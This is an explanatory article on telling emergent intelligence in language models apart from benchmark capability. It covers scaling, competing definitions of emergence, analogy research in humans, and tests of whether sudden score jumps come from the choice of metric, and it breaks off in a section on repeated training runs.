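# How to measure emergent intelligence in language models separately from benchmark capability

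## What people mean by emergence in language models

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every word or word fragment (a "token") that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This can produce an essay, a piece of software or the answer to a sum. Developers began building much larger models in about 2020, and these could do things that smaller ones could not. Researchers called this "emergence", a term borrowed from physics and biology.

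Borrowing the word "emergence" has caused trouble because it now refers to several claims that need quite different evidence. Some claims are about test scores, and others are about what happens inside the model. A few people go further and say that intelligence itself has emerged. Test scores measure capability, meaning what a system can do on a stated kind of task, regardless of how it does it. It is much less clear what they show about intelligence.

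### Training, loss and scale

A model consists mostly of parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random and that nobody sets by hand. Programmers write the training procedure, but they don't type in what the model learns from it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives as examples that apples grow on trees and that the verb "bring" needs an object. The procedure runs the model on a stretch of real text to get its probabilities for the next token, compares them with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text.

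The size of the model's error during this process is the training loss. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens),

the average penalty for having given the true token too low a probability. If the model gave the true token a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69. If it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. A lower loss means better prediction of text, and nothing in the formula mentions arithmetic, law or any other task.

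Scale means the size of a model, the amount of its training data or the amount of computation used to train it (counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs). *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes loss as following a power law in scale, roughly L ≈ a·C^(−b) for loss L and computation C, with only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude. Every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about the same fraction, so a developer can forecast a model's loss before training it.

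"Scale" can mean a model's size or the computation used to train it, and the two don't always rise together. Two Google DeepMind models from the early 2020s, Gopher and Chinchilla, took similar amounts of computation to train, yet Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters. Model size also explains less of the progress than it used to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the initial phase and from extra computation when models are used. The standard graph in debates about emergence, which plots scores against training computation, therefore leaves out much of what now raises scores.

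### From answers to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The best-known example of emergence comes from a simple benchmark in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers gave the model 2,000 random addition problems, with both numbers between 0 and 999. Each problem was written as a question in plain English and came after a few solved examples, a method called "few-shot prompting" that changes none of the model's parameters. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right, and the score was the percentage of correct answers.

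A score needs to be reported with the chance level, because random guessing gets almost nothing on three-digit addition but 25% on a test with four options per question. The score also depends on the prompt. The largest GPT-3 model got 80.2% on three-digit addition when the prompt included several solved examples and 65.5% when it included only one.

### The 2022 definition

Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose unevenly with model size. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the model with 175 billion got 80%. The loss fell smoothly across the same models. They argued that the two results are consistent because the loss averages over all kinds of text, and three-digit sums make up a minute part of it. They compared this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict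 than a single day.

A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its name and its standard definition. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. As scale increases, scores typically stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise well above chance. They collected dozens of cases. One of the more telling is Word in Context, a test of word meaning on which even the largest GPT-3 scored no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was to blame and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

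CSET points out that the paper's formal definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper plainly treats both as essential. Read literally, the definition would cover the basketball skills that a professional player has but lacked at age five, however gradually they developed.

The definition is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses it but notes that the suddenness is disputed. The main objection is that an all-or-nothing scoring rule can make steady progress look like a jump. The addition figures, however, are out of date. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) reports about 99% accuracy on three-digit addition for a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, which is smaller than the model that scored 8% in 2020. Yan's test was slightly different, since it kept only sums between 200 and 999.

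This is consistent with the warning by Wei and colleagues that the threshold is not a fixed property of an ability and might fall with better training data. In their own graphs, the rise on a benchmark of mixed arithmetic came at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA, a Google model. "Addition emerges at 175 billion parameters" is therefore a fact about one family of models, on one test, under one scoring rule, rather than about addition itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, requires in its definitions that a claim of emergence name the sequence of models, the distribution of tasks and the metric. It treats such a claim as a hypothesis to test rather than an explanation.

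### Three claims under one word

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) examine emergence from the perspective of complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts. They find three kinds of claims about emergence in the literature on language models.

Emergence can mean that a score jumps as models grow. Testing for such a jump requires scores from many closely spaced model sizes, under more than one scoring rule, and a comparison with forecasts made beforehand. The addition example is weak evidence because GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and nobody knows how the score changed between those sizes. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, raise the same problem for language models in general and expect that intermediate sizes would show a smooth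 transition.

Another claim is that a model has an ability nobody trained it for. Supporting this claim requires searching the training data for material from which the model could have learned the ability, and finding none. GPT-3's developers searched the training text for their 2,000 addition problems, in two common notations, and found 17. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from a failure to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation rather than recalling an answer. This is decent evidence that the model hadn't memorised the answers, but not that it learned to add without examples, because training text from the internet contains plenty of other sums.

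Rogers and Luccioni point out that "not trained for" can mean either that the training data held nothing relevant or that the developers did not know what the data held. In the second sense, they remark, training a language model becomes a very expensive way to find out what is on the web. For example, the web is full of recorded chess games, so it is no surprise that a chatbot can produce plausible chess moves. They know of no demonstrated case of emergence in the first, stronger sense, and outsiders cannot attempt to demonstrate one in commercial models whose training data is undisclosed. They also found researchers using "emergent" for whatever a model learns from its initial training data, which is close to the opposite of "not trained for".

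The third claim is that during training a language model forms an internal model of the world its text describes. To support this claim, researchers must find the representation in the network's activity, alter it, and see the output change to match the altered world. The usual example is OthelloGPT, a small network trained only on sequences of legal moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network, although the training data never showed the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider this kind of finding the most provocative of the three, but incomplete. They judge the evidence that the network relies on the supposed board model to be weak, and another study described that model as a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

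These claims are independent. Nobody scaled OthelloGPT up, so that result involved no jump. A score can also jump on a task that the training data fully covers. We therefore can't check a statement that an ability "has emerged" until we know which claim is meant.

### What the word means in complexity science

The older usage long predates language models, and its most cited text is the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different." Wei and colleagues also cite it, for the idea that a change in quantity can bring a change in quality. Krakauer and colleagues think this leaves out the main part, which is that a system with emergent properties can be described in a new, compact way that still predicts what the system will do.

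Their example is a fluid. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and a description at that level needs a position and a momentum for each, six numbers per molecule. Fluid dynamics throws nearly all of this away. It treats the water as a continuous substance and works with bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. An engineer can use it to calculate the flow through a pipe without knowing where a single molecule is. The bulk quantities "screen off" the molecules. Put in terms of probability,

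P(future flow | bulk state, every molecule) ≈ P(future flow | bulk state),

so that anyone who already knows the bulk state gains practically nothing from the molecular detail.

Emergence in this sense does not have to be sudden, as Krakauer and colleagues state explicitly. Physics has examples of abrupt change without emergence, and of emergence without abrupt change. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that ranges from physics to sociology, notes that water's density changes abruptly when it boils, but that liquid and gas do not differ in kind, because a suitable path through pressure and temperature turns one into the other with no jump. Glasses, by contrast, develop a new kind of behaviour smoothly as the material cools. Fluids also have abrupt transitions, as when a steady flow becomes turbulent, but the equations of fluid dynamics hold on both sides of the transition, so the compact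 description was there before the jump. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) apply the point to benchmarks in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, where they write that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense.

Complexity scientists do not all agree on the definition of emergence. McKenzie defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Applied to language models, with small models treated as the parts, this is close to the 2022 definition, and McKenzie is fairly willing to call the models' abilities emergent. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) uses another old sense, in which order across a whole system arises from local interactions with nothing coordinating them. Krakauer and colleagues' definition is more practical for measurement because it gives researchers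 something to look for besides the score.

It also sets a higher standard for language models than for water. Water molecules are all alike and nobody arranged them, so nobody built in the order that appears in bulk. Training adjusts a network's parameters individually, using text that already contains a great deal of human knowledge, so a good result may only reflect what was put in. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once its last component is in place. Its performance jumps from zero to perfect at that point, but no one would call the jump emergent.

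"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" distinguishes emergent capability from emergent intelligence, and reserves the second term for a system that solves many kinds of problem with a few compact concepts. A benchmark score measures only how many answers were right. A network that had found a general method of addition would get the same score as one that had stored the answer to every question on the test. Showing that intelligence has emerged therefore requires evidence of how the model produces its answers, as well as a higher score.

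## Deciding what would count as emergent intelligence

Anyone who tests a model for emergent intelligence should decide before seeing any results what would count as finding it. If two people disagree about whether a score of 90% on a physics exam shows understanding or stored answers, and neither wrote down beforehand what would change their mind, a score of 95% next year won't resolve their disagreement.

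### Calculators and the inverse-square law

Krakauer and colleagues explain their criterion by contrasting calculators with the inverse-square law. Engineers have built many efficient methods into calculators, such as the Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function by a sum of powers. Calculators have beaten people at arithmetic for over a century. Krakauer and colleagues still don't call them intelligent, because a calculator cannot draw an analogy between two of its methods or adapt one to a new task.

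Their example of intelligence is the inverse-square law. If something spreads out evenly from a point, then at distance r it covers a sphere of area 4πr². Its intensity is therefore

I = S / (4πr²),

where S is the strength of the source, and doubling the distance cuts the intensity to a quarter. With different constants, the same law describes gravity, the force between electric charges, sound and light. A person who has grasped why it holds can also adapt it. In a flat, two-dimensional world the effect would spread around a circle of length 2πr, so it would weaken as 1/r.

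Krakauer and colleagues describe emergent intelligence as doing "more with less", because a few ideas explain a growing number of phenomena. A system that needs a new routine for each new kind of problem does "more with more". In their view, a gifted mathematician works mainly by making analogies and is rather poor at calculation.

Krakauer and colleagues call a capability emergent when a system succeeds at a task because it has formed a new coarse-grained representation, meaning a compact description that drops detail and still predicts what matters. Emergent intelligence also requires the system to use such representations across a broad range of problems and adapt them with little change, while using few resources. The researchers think language models have shown emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence in them is unproven. They don't say how broad, how compact or how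 efficient is enough, so testers have to set those limits themselves.

### The five conditions in a language model

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions for emergence and expect at least some of them to hold in any real case. They treat a coarse-grained description as the minimum, so a model without one would not count as emergent, whatever else it did. They wrote the list for complex systems in general, so it needs some adapting before it can be applied to a language model.

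The scaling condition is that adding more of the same components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description. To look for this, researchers would train models that differ only in size and compare their internal organisation as well as their scores. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable experiment. The researchers trained models of controlled sizes from scratch. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information off a network's internal activity, to look for a representation of who did what to whom in a sentence. They also disabled neurons to see whether the models needed them for the task.

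An unusual error curve is not enough to show emergence. In "double descent", a network's error on new data falls as the network grows, then rises, then falls again, and some researchers have proposed this as a case of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues reject it because ordinary linear regression can also show double descent. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. Guth and Ménard found that the statistical pattern of the weights in a convolutional network, a type often used for images, changed form right at the peak of the curve, which suggests that the network had reorganised how it encoded its task.

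Criticality is a rapid change that brings a new organisation with it. In a language model, the evidence for it would be a jump in ability at the same moment as a change inside the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports this for small tasks such as copying a string or continuing a pattern. The ability appeared abruptly, at a point in training that varied with the model's random starting values. Each time, the model had just learned at least one relevant attention pattern, which determines the earlier tokens it draws on. The researchers could also bring out the ability in a version of the model saved earlier in training by copying learned patterns into it, so the patterns were a cause of the jump. This is good evidence of an emergent capability, though only on narrow tasks.

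Even so, the comparison with boiling water is loose, because temperature is a single quantity, while the "scale" of a language model combines a huge number of parameters and texts that all depend on one another.

Compression means that the model itself works from a compact version of its data. A researcher would look for a small set of internal variables such that

P(output | these variables, all internal activity) ≈ P(output | these variables),

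and would then alter the variables to check that the output changes to match. The board that OthelloGPT appears to represent is the usual candidate. There is also evidence against compression in larger models. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, who found that only an overwhelmingly large causal graph could faithfully describe their model's mechanisms, even in fairly simple cases.

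The novel bases condition also requires that the compact parts can be recombined. A screen mixes all its colours from red, green and blue, so those three form a basis. A compressed file is compact too, but nobody can build a new document from its pieces. In a language model, the evidence would be a modest number of internal features that the model combines in new ways to handle new inputs. Krakauer and colleagues say researchers know relatively little about whether language models have such a basis.

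Generalization means that what a system learns on one task helps it with another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests a limited form of this. If a model stored each fact once for every task to use, a fact that became available on one task should become available on the others at about the predicted time. The researchers tracked facts through saved training versions of two open models. The prediction failed for 47.9% of fact-task pairs in the 7-billion-parameter model and 50.3% in the 32-billion-parameter model, so the larger model did no better. This is evidence against a single shared store of knowledge, although a fact is much smaller than a concept like the inverse-square law. By contrast, Krakauer and colleagues cite language models that could extrapolate the behaviour of numerical systems over time without further training for the task.

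### Why good answers are not enough

Generalization is the only one of the five conditions that shows up directly in a model's answers. But those answers can mislead, because a model may succeed on a task that seems new by recalling similar examples or finding a shortcut. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) makes the same point about college entrance exams, whose answers may already be in the training data.

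Krakauer and colleagues also have a more general reason for distrusting behaviour as evidence of emergence, which is that a language model's orderly behaviour may only reflect the order in its training text. They call language models "knowledge-in" systems and contrast them with "knowledge-out" emergence, where order comes from the interaction of simple parts, as in water or a quartz crystal that produces a voltage when squeezed.

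Emergence is still possible in knowledge-in systems. Evolution shaped every bird in a flock, but a few local rules about keeping apart, lining up and staying close are enough to explain how the flock avoids an obstacle. This example is convincing because biologists can state both the local rules and the collective result, whereas people testing a language model often know only the collective result.

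*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) describes language as a supply of compact representations, such as those for exact numbers, that many minds have refined over time. A model that uses a compact concept may therefore have received it ready-made from its training text. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the more language already contains about the world, the weaker a claim of emergence becomes. This is convincing when the claim is that the model discovered the concept, but less so when the claim is that the model uses it intelligently. Physics students also learn the inverse-square law from a textbook, and this doesn't count against their intelligence.

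Havlík (2025) disagrees that testers need to find a compact description. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that the abilities of neural networks are genuinely emergent because they arise from many simple units interacting nonlinearly and cannot be derived from the behaviour of single neurons, and that the only way to find out what a network will be able to do is to train it. Havlík cites a finding that changing one initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter the outcome as much as redrawing all the weights. Havlík agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that a jump on a graph is a poor definition of emergence, and points out that if we had built only large models, we would have no small ones to compare them with.

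*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* uses a much stricter definition than Havlík's. It requires a single local rule, applied repeatedly until the system settles, which rules out even a deep convolutional network because its fixed layers set the number of rounds. An ordinary language model also has a fixed number of layers and would presumably fail too. Practically no ability of a large network is emergent under this definition, whereas practically every one is under Havlík's. Krakauer and colleagues' criterion is more useful for measurement because a given model could either pass or fail it.

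### Kilov's objection

In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Kilov (2026) accepts that the inverse-square law is a real case of emergent intelligence and that the criterion suggests useful tests. But Kilov objects that people rarely think by carrying a few general ideas from field to field by analogy. If intelligence meant that, most of what surgeons, accountants and chess masters do would not be intelligent. Kilov finds this absurd and concludes that the criterion is too strict.

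Kilov starts with a well-known series of experiments by Gick and Holyoak (1980, *Analogical Problem Solving*), who asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students had first read about a general attacking a fortress whose roads were mined so that only small groups could pass. The general split the army into small groups that converged on the fortress along different roads.

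In the experiment that matters most to Kilov, 27 students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, as if for a memory test, and then tackled the tumour problem. Of the 15 who got no hint, 3 found the solution, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of them had noticed the connection. The other 12 read an extra sentence saying that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them found the solution. The two groups remembered the story about equally well.

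| Experiment | No relevant story | Story, no hint | Story and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| II | 8% | – | 76% |
| IV | – | 3 of 15 | 11 of 12 |
| V | 1 of 10 | 41% and 35% in two groups | 76% by the end |

The 3 of 15 is a low figure from a small group. Pedone et al. (2001) report that in Gick and Holyoak's work, generally about 10% of participants solved the problem with no story, 30% with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% after a hint. Most people still miss the analogy unless someone points it out. Applying an analogy can also be difficult. Kilov cites a study by Novick and Holyoak in which only 50–68% of students managed to reuse a mathematical procedure on a new problem, even when the experimenters told them exactly which numbers matched.

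Kilov then argues that experts are no better. Chess masters remember positions from real games remarkably well, but lose most of their advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to arbitrary rule changes, as did expert accountants applying a new tax law. Radiologists did no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a picture book. Kilov explains that harder tasks leave less room for error, so the skills they need become more specialised, just as a corkscrew opens wine bottles better than a pocketknife but is useless for nearly everything else. Experts look flexible because they have met so many variations that little is new to them.

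Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Kilov cites a study in which surgeons' years of practice did not predict their scores on a virtual-reality simulator, but also cites one in which simulator scores were a poor predictor of performance on patients, so the simulator may just have been a bad imitation of surgery. Kilov also emphasizes that Garry Kasparov beat an opponent 4–0 at ordinary chess but only drew 3–3 against the same opponent a month later, when both could use computers. The draw fits the idea that Kasparov's advantage was in calculation, but it is only one short match.

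Great scientists seem to be a counterexample, since some of them find one unifying idea after another. Kilov replies that creative work may be closer to trial and error, in which people make many partly blind attempts and keep the few that succeed. With enough scientists, some will succeed repeatedly by luck. Kilov compares this to ten thousand people each tossing a coin twenty times, and says that about ten would get fifteen or more heads. The correct number is about 207, which strengthens the point. The comparison shows that luck could produce such careers, but doesn't establish that luck is the actual explanation.

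Kilov therefore pictures general intelligence differently, as an "archipelago of experts". It would consist of millions of specialised modules, each excellent in its own area, with no unifying principles and only weak links between them. Kilov argues that if we call human experts intelligent even though they work mostly from stored patterns, then to be consistent we must call such a machine intelligent too.

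### How the criterion could survive

Krakauer and colleagues wrote before Kilov, but their paper contains two possible answers. They say explicitly that intelligence in people means a general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly and with little effort, not impressive abilities. They could therefore accept that much expert performance is capability without contradicting themselves.

Krakauer and colleagues also emphasise how much people can learn from a few words. In one experiment they describe, monkeys and humans learned to match arbitrary symbols, with the correct matches depending on a hidden context. Both could learn the context by trial and error, and both then showed the same arrangement of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Humans could also reach that arrangement within minutes if someone explained the task. The researchers wrote in 2025 that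 nobody had yet shown instruction producing this kind of change in a language model.

Gick and Holyoak's hint didn't tell the students which story was relevant or how it matched the tumour problem, yet success rose from 20% to 92%. Most students could adapt the general's plan to a doctor's rays, but without the hint they had failed to notice that the plan was relevant. The experiment therefore shows that people often fail to retrieve an analogy they could reason with. Tests of language models should measure both retrieval and reasoning by giving the same problem with and without a hint. The tumour problem itself would be useless for this because it has been in print for decades along with its solution.

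People also use more analogies in conversation than in laboratory experiments. Kretz and Krawczyk (2014), in *Expert analogy use in a naturalistic setting*, recorded a weekly reading group of economists and found 97 analogies in 427 minutes. Of the analogies the two raters agreed on, 78% rested on shared structure without obvious surface resemblance, and 47% drew on a field outside economics. But about three quarters of the group were graduate students, and they mostly used analogies to give examples or help others picture something, not to solve problems. Kretz and Krawczyk also report that in an earlier study of biology laboratories, 98% of the analogies came from the same field or a neighbouring one, which fits Kilov's view much better.

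The criterion can be a matter of degree. A person may work mostly from stored patterns and occasionally from a general idea, and a model may do the same in different proportions. Kilov's evidence is a strong reason not to demand of a machine what most people can't do, and to include human results on the same task in any test of a model. It gives us less reason to stop measuring how much a system relies on general ideas, because that affects how it will handle problems nobody has tried on it.

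### Intelligence as broad competence

Others hold a functional view, on which a system that does well across a wide enough range of tasks is intelligent, whatever its inner workings. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next is work at the level of a doctorate or an olympiad gold medal, and the highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 they judged that leading language models met the lower two.

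*A Definition of AGI* (2025) applies a similar idea by scoring the breadth and depth of a system's skills from 0% to 100%. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) proposes dropping the word "intelligence" from evaluation and measuring generality directly. It argues that testing for intelligence assumes a real, general capacity behind the tasks, and that measuring generality doesn't require this assumption. The standard reply is that a developer can add breadth through training. As *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) recounts, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can acquire with enough training data.

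The views lead to different measurements. The functional view requires a wide sample of tasks, questions the model hasn't seen, and a fair comparison with people. Testers can arrange all of these without access to the model's internal activity. Kilov's view requires much the same tests, plus a map of where the system fails, because an average score across many areas of competence hides the failures between them. Krakauer and colleagues' criterion also requires altered versions of familiar problems, a record of the resources each solution used, and access to the model's internal activity. Outsiders usually can't get that access for a closed commercial model.

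A buyer who wants to know whether a system can do a particular job needs little beyond the functional view, but someone trying to predict how it will do on an unfamiliar job needs to know more about how it works. Reporting broad competence and the use of compact concepts separately is more informative than arguing over which should be called "intelligence".

### Writing the claim down

A testable claim specifies the system, the ability and the comparison, and states in advance which results would support or refute it. The example below is hypothetical, and its thresholds are illustrative.

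| Part of the claim | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The exact model, its settings and any tools | An open model with 70 billion parameters, no search or calculator, one attempt per question |
| Ability | The kind of task and its limits | Working out how an effect weakens with distance, for gravity, electric charge, sound, light and invented substances |
| Comparison | Smaller models, people or both | A model with 7 billion parameters trained on the same data, and first-year physics students |
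| Predicted evidence | Results that would support the claim, in behaviour and inside the model | Accuracy on invented substances is within 5 percentage points of accuracy on familiar ones. After one sentence saying that space has only two dimensions, the model switches from 1/r² to 1/r. The same few internal variables control the answer in every field, and the smaller model has no such variables |
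| Refuting evidence | Results that would make the claimant give it up | Accuracy drops by more than 20 points on invented substances, or the model needs many worked examples to switch, or altering the variables changes its answers about gravity and leaves those about sound alone |

A drop of between 5 and 20 points would be inconclusive, and the claimant should also say this in advance. If the model passed the behavioural tests but used separate variables for each field, it would have broad competence at this kind of problem without the shared concept. If the smaller model also passed everything, the concept might be real, but there would be no evidence that it had emerged with scale. Success on every test would establish that the model uses one compact concept across several fields. Showing emergent intelligence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense would require similar results for many largely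 unrelated concepts.

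## Checking whether a sudden jump comes from the metric

A graph of scores can show a sudden jump even if the models improved steadily. The cause may be the scoring rule (the metric), luck in training, the mix of questions, or the examples in the prompt. Testers can check each of these in turn, then check whether the jump could have been predicted from smaller models. The metric comes first because rescoring requires only the models' saved answers and their probabilities, with no new training.

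### Changing the metric

Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. Exact-match scoring, the rule behind GPT-3's addition results, gives a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is p multiplied by itself L times:

accuracy ≈ p^L.

A partial-credit rule could instead count the wrong tokens, which number L(1 − p) on average. For an answer of ten tokens, the two rules give very different pictures of the same models:

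| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three errors per answer and adds 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors but adds about 80 points. The training loss on a token is −log p, so if the loss on each answer token falls smoothly with scale, p rises smoothly too. Exact-match accuracy is e^(−L × loss), which then stays near zero for a long time before climbing steeply.

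A short test makes a jump look more sudden than it is. A model with 0.1% accuracy has about a 90% chance of getting nothing right on 100 questions, and it would then score the same as a model that can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that reported emergent abilities came from the choice of metric rather than from sudden changes in the models. They tested four GPT-3 family models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and scored the same outputs in two ways. Under exact match, accuracy on longer answers jumped suddenly as model size increased. The models improved steadily with size when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. When the researchers added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above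 chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as expected from p^L, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens.

The formula p^L is an approximation, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that its assumption that errors are independent is false. Errors in a sum often occur together, since one missed carry can make several digits wrong. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all ten tokens right or none, exact-match accuracy equals p and the metric adds no steepness. Testers should therefore measure p and compare p^L with the actual accuracy before attributing a jump to the metric.

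Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation because the answer is usually a single token. The steepness comes from grading only the model's top choice. If the probability of the right answer to a two-option question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the grade goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

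Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92% of the abilities on a hand-made list appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grading. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most jumps would appear under popular metrics even if the metrics didn't cause them. More directly, the jumps that Google's LaMDA models showed under multiple-choice grading disappeared when the team used the Brier score on the same tasks.

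The researchers also created jumps on purpose in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to emerge suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly.

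The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this and say that some abilities may really appear abruptly. They also warn about how many combinations of task, metric and model family can be searched for jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (they put it at about a million). A few of these would show a jump by chance.

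### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Partial credit based on edit distance can give a high score to an answer that is far off in value. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 is one edit from correct but off by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results of the larger test on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. Both kinds of plot are legitimate. A logarithmic plot helps forecasters see a trend among models that almost always fail, while a linear plot shows how often a user would get a correct answer.

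A model's usefulness can jump even when the quantity underlying its score improves smoothly. An accountant, for example, can't use a total with one wrong digit. In the table above, a ten-token answer is right one time in nine at p = 0.80 and nine times in ten at p = 0.99, which may be enough to turn a useless tool into a useful one. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about policy, where the outcome people care about may be all-or-nothing. A report on a jump should therefore show the curves for both the smooth quantity and the all-or-nothing score.

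Some jumps also appear under metrics that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues report this for four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, including translation between French and English. The translation case is doubtful because a metric can give partial credit and still change sharply when the error rate changes slightly. Another report of a jump in French-to-English translation used BLEU, which compares runs of up to four words with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU can give zero to an answer with no matching run of four words, and in their simulations it falls sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

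Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were two sets of school and professional exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

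The researchers checked the exam questions with two continuous metrics, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, which at first seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues. But a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75,

where lower is better and the sum runs over all four options. The early improvement only brought the models to about this level. They had stopped being confidently wrong, but they had not begun to pick out right answers.

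Du and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition, on which an ability is emergent if models with higher training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In symbols, with scores adjusted so that chance is zero,

score = f(loss) if loss < η, and 0 otherwise,

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. The definition explains why a small model trained on a lot of text can beat a larger one that has seen less. What their graphs show at the threshold, however, is a bend rather than a leap, since scores climb gradually once they leave chance.

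The definition works only within one family of models. Loss depends on the training text and on how the developer cuts text into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 for one company's model can't be compared with a loss of 2.2 for another's. In a 2025 experiment described by Berti and colleagues, Elhady and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model further on a new language, either alone or with 20% English mixed in. Both versions predicted the new language equally well, but their benchmark scores differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the score of the version with English jumped by eight points, while the other's never rose sharply. This doesn't refute the claim by Du and colleagues, which they limited to models trained on the same text, but it shows that a tester can't determine which abilities a model has from loss alone.

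### Repeating the training run

A number called the seed sets a model's random starting parameters and the order of its training text, so two runs that differ only in seed produce different models. Graphs of scores against model size usually show one run per size because large runs are expensive.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on addition problems with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of networks that could handle the longer sums and one of networks that mostly couldn't. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result stayed low and then jumped at the size where successes began to outnumber failures.

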